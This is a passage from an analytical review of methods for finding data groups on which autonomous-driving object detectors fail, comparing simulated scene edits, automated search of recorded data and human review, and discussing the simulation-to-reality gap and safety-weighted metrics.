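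They then compared a detector's results on real and artificial darkness. They matched each well-lit person with a person of similar size in a real dark photograph and darkened the well-lit image to the same level. Over three runs of 500 pairs each, most scores for the two sets were too close to tell apart. Dimming every pixel without adding noise gave a poorer match. The scores did differ when a box needed an IoU of at least 0.80 to count as correct. The detector may have responded to a difference between the images, or annotators may have drawn less accurate boxes on the real dark photographs.

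The artificial images revealed a failure that did not show up in the real ones. On real photographs, the detector did about equally well at every brightness. But fewer than 100 people in the test set averaged under 100 electrons per pixel, so the darkest of the ten brightness bands also included better-lit people. When Pais and colleagues darkened the same 500 people step by step, mAP fell from about 30% at 1,000 electrons to 10% or less at 10 electrons, and the detector found nobody below 3.5 electrons.

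This is what group discovery should achieve, but the real photographs do not confirm that failure. In the comparison with real darkness, the researchers adjusted the gain, which brightens the recorded signal, to match the dark photograph's camera setting, but the failure appeared when the gain was left unchanged. A real camera usually raises its gain at night, so it might avoid some of the drop. The real test set also contains almost no people at the light levels where detection stopped completely. Photographs of people in near-darkness, taken with the camera's normal automatic settings, would show whether the failure occurs in real images.

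### One car in front of another

Boreiko and colleagues made a similar check of BEV2EGO, their method for generating streets around cars. No dataset of real photographs matched their generated scenes in the position, heading, colour and type of every car, so they tested only occlusion. They cut cars out of real photographs and slid one in front of another, making 600 images on six backgrounds. They then compared occlusion's effect on the detectors' failure scores in these images with its effect in generated scenes, using only cars seen from the side.

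The average rank correlation was 0.91, where 1 would mean identical order. Boreiko and colleagues conclude that their findings translate well to real images, which is reasonable for occlusion seen from the side. But a composite of real cars is not quite a real photograph, since the cut edges, light and shadows may not fit. The test also does not cover colour, heading, car type or background, and many of their reported errors depend on these, such as the misidentified sports car near a lake.

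It is also unclear what they ranked. They say they averaged the correlation "across occlusion rates", which suggests that they ranked the detectors at each level of occlusion. If so, 0.91 means that the detectors kept roughly the same order. With five detectors, swapping two neighbours gives a correlation of 0.90, so the result would amount to about one such swap per level. This helps someone choosing between detectors, but someone looking for one detector's weak groups would need the correlation across groups.

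### Real drives and their digital copies

*Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real* offers a larger comparison, with real street scenes and 3D detectors. The researchers rebuilt recorded drives from two South Korean districts in a simulator that already contained the roads and buildings. They replaced each car, lorry and bus with the most similar model in the simulator's library. A generator then turned the simulated images into photorealistic ones. Three detectors trained on real images from these districts achieved these mAPs on the real, simulated and photorealistic versions of the validation drives.

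| Detector | Real recording | Simulator copy | Photorealistic copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PETR | 60.4 | 31.1 | 35.5 |
| DETR3D | 53.4 | 30.8 | 37.0 |
| FCOS3D | 52.2 | 24.8 | 32.0 |

Each detector's mAP on the simulator copies was roughly half its mAP on the recordings, and on the photorealistic copies it was 59% to 69%. PETR led DETR3D by 7.0 points on the recordings and by 0.3 on the simulator copies, but trailed it by 1.5 on the photorealistic copies. An engineer who used the copies to choose between them could therefore pick the detector that performs worse on real streets.

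Photorealistic copies closed only part of the gap. The Fréchet inception distance, a standard measure of how much two sets of images differ, fell from 101.3 for the simulator copies to 12.7 for the photorealistic ones. The detectors recovered much less of their performance than one would expect from that drop.

Misplaced vehicles probably explain some of what remained. The researchers scored every version against the boxes from the original recording, but the corners of the copied vehicles were off by 0.57 metres on average, and the IoU of real and copied boxes in the image averaged only 60%. A detector that located a copied car perfectly could therefore lose credit. Also scoring the copies against the simulator's own boxes would separate placement errors from the effect of appearance. Reporting cars, lorries and buses separately would show whether the order of the groups stayed the same,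 which the combined mAP does not.

A simpler comparison needs no labels. *Diffusion-guided Generalizable Enhancer for Urban Scene Reconstruction* (2026) compares a detector's predictions on a real image with its predictions on a reconstruction of the scene from the same viewpoint. This measures how well the reconstruction preserves what the detector responds to, but not whether the detector is right. If the detector misses a cyclist in both images, the comparison doesn't reveal the error, even though this is the kind of failure a group search most needs to find.

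### A simulated pass and a real crash

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, compared two whole driving systems using a small robot car on indoor tracks and matching tracks in a simulator. One system steered directly from camera images, and the other used lidar to locate obstacles and then planned a path. They tested each system in four ways: in pure simulation, with a real car receiving simulated sensor data, with a real car and virtual objects inserted into its sensor data, and with everything real.

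On an easy course, both systems succeeded every time in every mode. The table shows how often they failed on a course with an obstacle on a bend, and in a different room that the camera system had not seen in training. A failure means the car hit an obstacle or left the lane.

| System and setting | All real | Pure simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Real car, virtual objects inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
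| Camera, hard course | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, new room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 |
| Lidar, hard course | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Lidar, new room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | 0 of 3 |

For the camera system, simulation reversed the real ranking, making the hard course look impossible and the new room look safe. A team that followed this ranking would have worked on the wrong problem. The system had learned from real images, so the simulated ones may have caused errors near obstacles. Lambertenghi and colleagues think the simulator's unchanging visuals hid the differences that caused the real failures in the new room.

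The lidar failures came from perception. When the planner was given the true positions of the obstacles, the car completed all eight runs, both in reality and in simulation. The weakness appeared with the real lidar but not in simulation, where the lidar data was too clean.

The number of runs is small. A split as uneven as the lidar system's four failures in eight against none in eight would arise by chance about 8% of the time, but the camera system's five failures against none are unlikely to be due to chance. An indoor robot also differs greatly from a car in traffic, and CARLA's images are more detailed than those of the simulator used here. Still, the best results came from keeping the real sensor data and adding only the objects under test. This supports editing real photographs rather than rendering whole streets, provided the edits don't introduce errors of their own.

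More realistic rendering may also help. *Cam2Sim* (2026) rebuilds a recorded drive inside CARLA and replaces the standard rendering with views from 3D Gaussian splatting. With these views, a camera-based driving model's behavior was closer to its behavior on the real road, but the test covered only one urban scenario.

### The same output for a different reason

Simulation can help engineers find a group on which the detector does badly in reality, even if the reasons for failure differ. But to fix the failures using simulated data, they may need the reasons to match. For example, a detector might miss simulated bicycles because the renderer blurs thin spokes, and miss real ones because riders hide the frame. Simulation would correctly rank bicycles among the weak groups, but training on more simulated bicycles might only teach the detector to cope with blurred spokes.

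*Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to compare the evidence a model uses in a real image with the evidence it uses in the image's synthetic counterpart. A program maps the decisive evidence in each image.

1. It runs the model and reduces the output to one number, such as the steering value.
2. It sets a target 0.1 away from that number.
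3. It adjusts the pixels little by little to move the output towards the target, while keeping the changes small and the picture smooth.
4. Among the altered images that got at least 80% of the way, it keeps the one that changed least.
5. It records how much each pixel changed.

The third step minimises

(*s*(*x*′) − target)² + *w* × mean |*x*′ − *x*| + *λ* × roughness of *x*′

where *x* is the original image, *x*′ the altered one and *s* the number that sums up the output. The weights *w* and *λ* control how strongly the program avoids large changes and rough pictures. If the largest changes fall on the lane markings, small changes there were an efficient way to move the output, which suggests that the model relies on them. The program averages each map over a 16 × 16 grid and takes the mean squared difference between the real and synthetic maps. A small difference means that the model used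 similar evidence in both.

The researchers applied this to 96 photographs from KITTI, a dataset of real driving, and to counterparts that ten image generators made in the style of Virtual KITTI, its computer-animated copy. They tested three systems. One predicts a steering angle, one marks the drivable road and one marks lane lines. None was an object detector. This gave 96 × 10 × 3 = 2,880 cases.

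In 426 cases (14.8%), the synthetic image ranked high on visual similarity and matching output but also high on evidence mismatch. If the two rankings were unrelated, chance would produce about 389 such cases (13.5%), only 37 fewer. This suggests that good apparent matches are of very little use for judging the evidence, rather than that they are especially suspect.

The correlations between output agreement and evidence distance also suggest that matching outputs did not come from matching evidence. If they had, the correlations would be strongly negative. They were +0.22 for steering, −0.14 for drivable road and −0.09 for lane lines. On 60 image pairs from two other scenes, all three were between −0.07 and −0.02.

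This result calls for caution because the synthetic images were often poor matches for the real ones. The areas that the road system marked as drivable in the real and synthetic images had an average IoU of only 0.45, and the lane-line outputs scored 0.12 out of 1 for agreement. A case could therefore rank high only because the others were worse. A simulator that reproduced the outputs closely might preserve more of the evidence.

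The measure of evidence is also uncertain. When Safaei and colleagues calculated the evidence from the model's gradients instead, the two methods agreed well for drivable road (a correlation of 0.87) but barely agreed for steering (0.13) and lane lines (0.11). An unreliable measure would also correlate weakly with the output. The gradient method gave weak correlations too, so the general finding does not depend on one method, but the distance for any single image or generator deserves little trust.

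A separate experiment shows that the measure can detect a real change in evidence. The researchers put a small patch in the corner of the images, then trained one copy of the steering system to steer by the patch's brightness and another to ignore the patch and keep using the road. They then set the brightness so that both copies agreed equally well with the original system's output, so comparing outputs could not tell them apart. However, the evidence map of the first copy concentrated on the patch at 3.5 times the level expected by chance, and its evidence distance from the original system was about twice that of the copy that used the road. The researchers could not build an equivalent test for the road and lane-line systems.

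Using the measure to train better generators did not work. Nine of the ten generators were trained with extra signals based on output agreement, evidence or both, and none had a significantly smaller evidence distance than the plain one. The three that aimed to match the steering system produced visibly broken images. An earlier study by the same team had found an improvement from adjusting a generator's settings instead of retraining the whole network. The test conditions also differed, so it isn't clear why the newer attempt failed.

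A heat map shows that the evidence moved, but an engineer also needs to know which parts of the scene it moved from and to. *C-DFF* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) uses a segmentation model to label the parts of each image as road, building, sky and so on, then averages the evidence within each label. The paper compared KITTI with Virtual KITTI itself, using 2,126 image pairs. For the drivable-road system, cars, poles and walls carried more weight in the synthetic images, while buildings, fences and trucks carried less. A developer could then check how the simulator draws those things. But the list depends on which synthetic images are tested. In the later study with generated images, poles carried less weight on average.

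## What does automated discovery offer over human review?

Automated discovery mainly makes it easier to test a suspected cause, because a program can try the same change in hundreds of scenes, while a reviewer usually has only a few failures to compare. People still choose what the program may vary, set its thresholds and decide which poorly performing groups matter. Automated search of recorded data is an alternative to both scene editing and human review.

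### Who does what at each stage

| Stage | Human review | Search of recorded data | Simulated edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing a failure | Takeovers, crashes and poor test results reveal it | A program compares predictions with labels | A program compares scores before and after each edit |
| Proposing a cause | People look for what the failures share | A program suggests groups, and people often have to name them | People choose what can vary, and a program picks the values |
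| Testing the cause | People look for more examples | A program measures errors on matching images | A program repeats the edit in many scenes |
| Judging plausibility | Rarely needed, because the scene happened | Rarely needed | A model favours likely edits, and people check the rest |
| Ranking by danger | People | People | People |
| Ordering data | People choose the groups and pay for labels | People choose, and a program finds matching images | People choose, and the simulator renders labelled images |

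Simulated edits are most useful for testing a suspected cause of failure. A reviewer who suspects that bicycles cause errors has to find more recordings of them, while a program can add the same bicycle to a hundred existing streets. The program also records the edits that caused no errors, so engineers can calculate a failure rate. They can't do this from a folder of failed images, because they don't know how many similar images the detector handled well.

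Human review is better for judging plausibility, and someone still has to check that an edited scene could occur, even when a masked language model proposes the edits. At one minute per edit, Resnick's team would have needed about 17 hours to check every model-guided edit that greatly changed the score, compared with 22 hours for the random ones. Engineers could reduce the checking further by reviewing only the top-ranked groups.

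### What "pseudo-automatic" leaves to people

Resnick and colleagues call their method "pseudo-automatic" in the abstract and never define the word. In their conclusion, they write that it finds and prioritises groups "without humans in the loop". That is true of the middle of the process, where a program makes the edits, scores them and sorts the results without anyone labelling an image, but "pseudo-automatic" fits the whole process better. They seem to treat automation as a matter of degree, since they also complain that random edits reduce it by giving people more to verify.

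Before the program started, people chose which properties it could change and which vehicles and weather patterns it could use. Afterwards, they decided which results to rank and where to put the cut-off between hard and easy groups.

For the vehicles in the published ranking, lowering the cut-off from 10% to 5% would double the number of vehicle types a team has to collect, from three to six. A 10% cut-off would select only the three bicycles, and a 5% cut-off would add the Kawasaki motorcycle, the Cybertruck and the Cola truck. A team can't choose a cut-off from the ranking alone, because the choice depends on its budget and on how much it would gain from fixing the weaker cases.

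The simulator's contents also limit what the search can find. More computing time helps with rare items, but if CARLA has no mattress, the program can't put one on the road, whether it tries 10,000 edits or 10 million.

A reviewer watching recordings doesn't have this limit. Suppose a reviewer notices that a detector reports a cyclist whenever a car carries a bicycle on a rear rack. Someone can then build that car for the simulator, and the program can test it on many streets, with and without the bicycle. This division of work seems the most sensible to me, since people are good at noticing the unexpected but would struggle to repeat a comparison 500 times.

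### Searching recorded data

A program can also look for weak groups in images a team has already collected and labelled. This avoids the simulation-to-reality gap, and the images can contain things that no simulator's library includes. *HiBug2* (2025) describes a tool that tags images with attributes and searches for combinations of tags with many errors. Tags work well for simple properties but poorly for relationships. For example, the tags "bicycle" and "occluded" don't show whether a person or a parked car hides the bicycle.

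Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GH-ESD*, use full sentences instead. Their method has four steps.

1. A large language model lists conditions that might make the task hard, such as a bicycle at night.
2. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text, describes regions of some of the images. The language model turns recurring features of these descriptions into more hypotheses.
3. For each hypothesis and each object, the vision-language model answers whether the description fits.
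4. A program keeps the hypotheses for which the detector makes more errors as the fit gets better.

The third step produces a matching score between 0 and 1 from the model's internal scores for answering "yes" and "no":

*c* = e^yes ÷ (e^yes + e^no)

If the score for "yes" is 2 higher than the score for "no", *c* is 0.88. In the fourth step, the program sorts the objects with *c* above 0.5, slides a window along the list, and fits a straight line to the errors in each window. It keeps the hypothesis if the steepest line has a slope above 0.2.

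Taking the steepest line makes it easy to pass by chance. A window can contain as few as five objects. If their matching scores are 0.90, 0.91, 0.92, 0.93 and 0.94, and the detector misses only the last, the slope is 20, a hundred times the cut-off. But the results don't depend on this rule. Zhang's team also tried a rank correlation that had to be both strong and statistically significant, and it did about as well (0.78 against 0.77 on a measure that combines precision and recall).

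Both rules can miss a group that is uniformly hard. If a detector misses 60% of the bicycles in a group regardless of how well they match the description, the miss rate shows no upward trend.

To test the method, Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark from more than 12,000 images of everyday scenes, driving and faces. Three experienced researchers studied the errors of four detectors and defined 21 groups, such as dumpsters that look like trucks, and then another 21 for a segmentation model. Annotators spent 1,500 hours, or about nine months of full-time work for one person, matching errors to the groups and correcting labels. Ordinary human review would not need such complete annotation.

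| Result on the detection groups | GH-ESD | HiBug2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the ten best-matching objects that belonged to the expert group | 73% | 63% |
| Groups returned | 102 | 3,666 |
| Returned groups related to an expert group | 74% | 36% |
| Expert groups found | 90% | 71% |

The number of groups may matter most in practice, because an engineer can read 102 sentences in an afternoon, but 3,666 combinations of tags would need another round of sorting.

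However, the benchmark is easier than a real dataset. For objects outside the expert groups, Zhang's team replaced the detectors' output with the correct answers, so every remaining error belonged to a group that the experts had defined. Real data also contain thousands of errors that fit no pattern. The language model that wrote the hypotheses, Gemini 2.5 Pro, also judged whether they were related to the expert groups, and it may have favoured its own wording. The benchmark treats the experts' groups as the right answers, so it measures how much of their work a program reproduces but gives no credit for finding a real group that they overlooked.

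Most of the success came from what the language model already knew. When the method used only the hypotheses from the first step, 62% of its top ten objects were correct, compared with 21% when it used only those drawn from the images. The method therefore works more like a checklist of known difficulties than a way to find unexpected ones. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that no search can reveal failures that are too rare in the dataset, and they expect larger searches to need closer cooperation with people.

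The group of bicycles partly hidden by a person also proved useful for training. Fine-tuning a detector on all the training images with bicycles raised bicycle AP from 27.2 to 28.6. Giving extra weight to images that matched the group raised it to 33.6, using only existing labels. The result conflicts with earlier evidence, cited by Resnick's team, that weighting weak groups brings no advantage. But Zhang and colleagues don't report a run that gave the same extra weight to randomly chosen bicycle images, so the weighting method itself may explain some of the gain.

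A person who hides part of a bicycle is usually riding it, so recorded images can't easily separate the effect of the bicycle being partly hidden from the effect of it being ridden. Simulated edits could help by showing the same bicycle with and without its rider.

### How well do people use these tools?

Someone usually has to look at the images a search returns and say what they have in common. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* tested this step with 15 computer science students. Each student saw 12 sets of 20 photographs and described, for each set, a group on which the model did badly. The model only had to recognise whether an object such as a train or a giraffe was present, without drawing a box around it.

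Some sets of images came from Domino or PlaneSpot, programs that cluster similar images with many errors, and the others were random samples of the model's errors. The researchers gathered images that fitted each description and called the description correct if the model's accuracy on them was at least 20 percentage points lower than usual. Of the descriptions based on Domino's sets, 73% were correct, compared with 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for random errors. Only Domino's lead over random errors was statistically significant.

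The random errors are the study's closest equivalent to unaided human review, but they probably understate what a team of experts can do, because experts know their detector and can look at far more than 20 images at a time.

A set that looked consistent was no more likely to reveal a real weakness. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all Domino and PlaneSpot descriptions. This can happen because the programs look for errors. Suppose a model misses 10% of trains, with or without snow. It will miss about 100 of 1,000 trains photographed in snow, and a program can fill a page with 20 of those misses. Anyone who sees the page could easily conclude that snow is the problem. Testing with simulated edits largely avoids this mistake because it counts successes as well as errors.

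People also disagreed about what they saw. Three students described each set. For the sets from Domino and PlaneSpot, all three gave the same description in only 25% of cases, and each gave a different one in 30%. Two teams that start with the same images may therefore order different data if they rely on different reviewers.

*Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) describes AdaVision, a tool that keeps people involved throughout the search. A person types a description such as "stop sign" and marks whether the model handled each retrieved image correctly. AdaVision then searches a collection of five billion images for ones similar to the failures, while a language model suggests new descriptions to try.

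Forty people who had studied machine learning at graduate level tried AdaVision. Each spent 15 to 20 minutes with the full tool and the same time with a version that searched only by description. They found nearly twice as many failures with the full tool. Twelve people found at least two weak groups with it, but only one did so with the simpler version. Sixteen of the 40 tested a commercial detector from Google on bicycles and stop signs, and found that it missed both when snow partly covered them.

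Gao and colleagues also compared the groups that people found with groups from Domino, this time with programs writing the descriptions. They collected new images for each description and measured how often two image classifiers failed on them.

| Source of the descriptions | Failures, ViT-H/14 | Failures, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain photographs of each category | 1.3% | 15.7% |
| Domino, first captioning program | 8.6% | 20.4% |
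| Domino, second captioning program | 7.3% | 25.5% |
| People using AdaVision | 28.5% | 56.9% |

These figures exclude Domino descriptions that made no sense or didn't mention the object in question. Those were about 62% of the descriptions from the first captioning program and 33% from the second.

Domino did well when students described its sets and badly when captioning programs did, which suggests that people helped most by naming the groups. This is only an inference, because the two studies used different models and images. The captioning programs are also old, and GH-ESD's results suggest that newer language models write much better descriptions. The comparison with AdaVision was unequal too, because its users could draw on five billion images while Domino had only a standard test set.

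The groups AdaVision found were good training data for repairing the model. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-H/14 on 600 images from 30 of the groups, which raised its accuracy on other images from those groups from 72.6% to 91.2%. Fine-tuning on 600 ordinary images of the same categories raised it to 82.5%. Repairing a detector this way would take more work, because AdaVision's users only mark images as passes or failures, and someone would still have to draw the bounding boxes.

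*HiBug2* also includes a user study, but it had only four participants and measured which of two tools they preferred, not whether either tool helped them find real weaknesses.

### RISC and its "human heuristic"

One recent method appears to outperform human judgement in a direct comparison. Hüger (2026), in *Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC*, proposes choosing test images by risk. A language model suggests dangerous conditions for pedestrian detection, an engineer selects some of them and gives each a weight, and a program tags images that seem to match. An image's risk score is the sum of the weights of the conditions it is tagged with. Hüger scored 1,000 street photographs and selected the 200 with the highest scores. The "critical failure discovery" rate for these was 98.5%, compared with 34.0% for 200 random images and 35.0% for a "human heuristic".

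The human heuristic was a fixed rule meant to represent obvious difficulties, and no person reviewed any images. The rule was also weak, since its selection contained about as many images with small or partly hidden pedestrians as the random selection did.

Much of the gap comes from how Hüger defined a critical failure, which requires that the detector missed a pedestrian in the image and that the image belongs to at least one risk group. Only 366 of the 1,000 images belonged to one. A random sample of 200 would contain about 73 such images, so its expected score could not exceed 36.6% even if the detector failed on every image. The sample scored 34.0%, or 68 critical failures. If it contained the expected 73 images from risk groups, the detector failed on about 93% of them, not far below the 98.5% for the selected images.

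Failures were also easy to find in these images. The detector missed 95.5% of the pedestrians in the random sample, so almost any image with a pedestrian would contain a failure. In the selected images, it missed 87.3%.

Another problem is that the program used the detector's own boxes to tag small pedestrians, crowds and people near vehicles. If the detector missed everyone in a sharp daylight photograph, the image would get no tags and a risk score of zero, and its failures would not count as critical. Hüger acknowledges that the tags may share the detector's weaknesses and says the results measure how productive the selection was, not how robust the detector is. Within those limits, RISC is a reasonable way to choose a small set of images for review, covering conditions that an engineer already worries about, but the experiment doesn't show that it chooses better than an engineer would.

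None of these studies compared simulated edits with expert review on equal budgets. Resnick's team compared their edits with random edits and with collecting low-scoring scenes, but not with people. A fair trial would give two teams the same detector and the same number of working hours, counting the time the simulation team spends building vehicles and checking edits. Each team would submit its ten worst groups, and a third team would measure the detector on new photographs of all 20. Without such a trial, we can only guess how much time or money automated discovery saves.

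### Hard groups and dangerous groups

A detector can do poorly on a group of data without putting anyone in danger. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) gives the example of a car moving forward, for which missing an obstacle ahead is far more serious than missing one behind, although average precision (AP) counts both misses the same.

Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, estimate how hard a car would have to brake to avoid a missed object. If the object moves at a constant speed, the required braking is

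*a* = (*v* − *u*)² ÷ (2 × (*R* − (*v* − *u*) × *t*))

where *v* is the car's speed, *u* the object's speed in the same direction, *R* the distance between them and *t* the reaction time, which they set at 0.3 seconds. Take a car travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h). For a stopped van 50 metres ahead, the formula gives 2.5 m/s², which is moderate braking. At 20 metres it gives 7.3 m/s², an emergency stop. If the van is 20 metres ahead but moving at 13 metres per second, the answer is only 0.1 m/s². The detector has made the same mistake each time.

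Kaul's team applied measures of this kind to two collections of real driving and found that 65% to 93% of detection errors fell below their thresholds for concern. On nuScenes, one of three detection systems missed a car 10,671 times, and 2,379 of these misses seemed to require braking of at least 4 m/s². But about 90% of those cars were never within 1.75 metres of the test car's path, measured sideways, which leaves roughly 240 cases, or 2% of all the misses. The method flagged the others because it allows for any movement within set limits and ignores lanes. Kaul and colleagues therefore recommend it for choosing which failures to examine, not for certifying that a system is safe.

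The location of an error matters too. If one detector places a lorry one metre too close and another places it one metre too far away, both boxes can have the same IoU, but the second error leaves the car with less room than the planner calculates. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a score that penalises the second error more. Across detectors, this score's correlation with the collision rate in simulated driving was 0.925, compared with 0.699 for mAP, so the safety score accounted for about 86% of the variation in collision rates and mAP for about half.

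Liao and colleagues also trained a driving model to pay more attention to the near side of each object. Its standard detection score fell slightly, from 52.4 to 51.5, but the share of its planned paths that led to a collision fell by almost 30%, from 0.111% to 0.078%. A team that chose between the two versions by detection score would therefore have picked the one with more collisions. They tested the model on recorded drives, in which other vehicles can't react to the car, so the reduction may not carry over to real traffic.

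Small errors can be dangerous when they occur in the wrong combination. In *EMPERROR*, Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues (2025) trained a model to imitate a real detector's mistakes, then searched for plausible mistakes that would make a planner crash. With one detector, the share of scenes with a collision rose from 3.4% to 6.2%. The errors that caused these collisions were no larger than the detector's usual ones, but they made the planner brake suddenly or accelerate in stationary traffic. The planner was simple, and a commercial one might crash less often. *EPSM* (2025) makes a similar point about detecting objects and lanes together, where high precision and recall can hide errors that could cause severe accidents.

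Most of these studies compare whole detectors or individual errors, but engineers could apply the same reasoning to data groups. In this invented example, a serious miss is one that would force the car to brake hard.

| Group | Encounters per 1,000 km | Missed | Misses that are serious | Serious misses per 1,000 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycles parked behind railings | 200 | 50% | 0.1% | 0.1 |
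| Cyclists in the lane ahead | 20 | 10% | 20% | 0.4 |
| Cars in the lane ahead | 1,000 | 1% | 5% | 0.5 |

Ranking the groups by danger reverses their order by difficulty. A search like Causal Scene BERT estimates only how hard each group is. A simulator can help fill in the next column, because it contains every vehicle's position and speed, and engineers can run the planner after each edit to see whether the car brakes in time. But the number of encounters with each group has to come from real-road data.

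Each weight in RISC is meant to reflect how severe a miss would be, how common the condition is, how difficult detection is and how likely people are to trust the system too much. Hüger set the weights by judgement, and they are not entirely consistent. He explains the low weights for blur and glare partly by their rarity in the 1,000 photographs, but night scenes were even rarer and received the second-highest weight. An engineer might well defend that choice, since darkness is common on real roads. The example shows how much a ranking by danger can depend on one person's decisions.

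The invented table also gives every serious miss the same weight, although a collision is likely to injure a cyclist more severely than someone in a car. If the team counts a serious miss of a cyclist as twice as bad as one of a car, cyclists score 0.8 and rank above cars, which score 0.5. If the team counts it as 1.2 times as bad, cyclists score 0.48 and rank just below cars. People have to choose this weight, though accident records can inform the choice.
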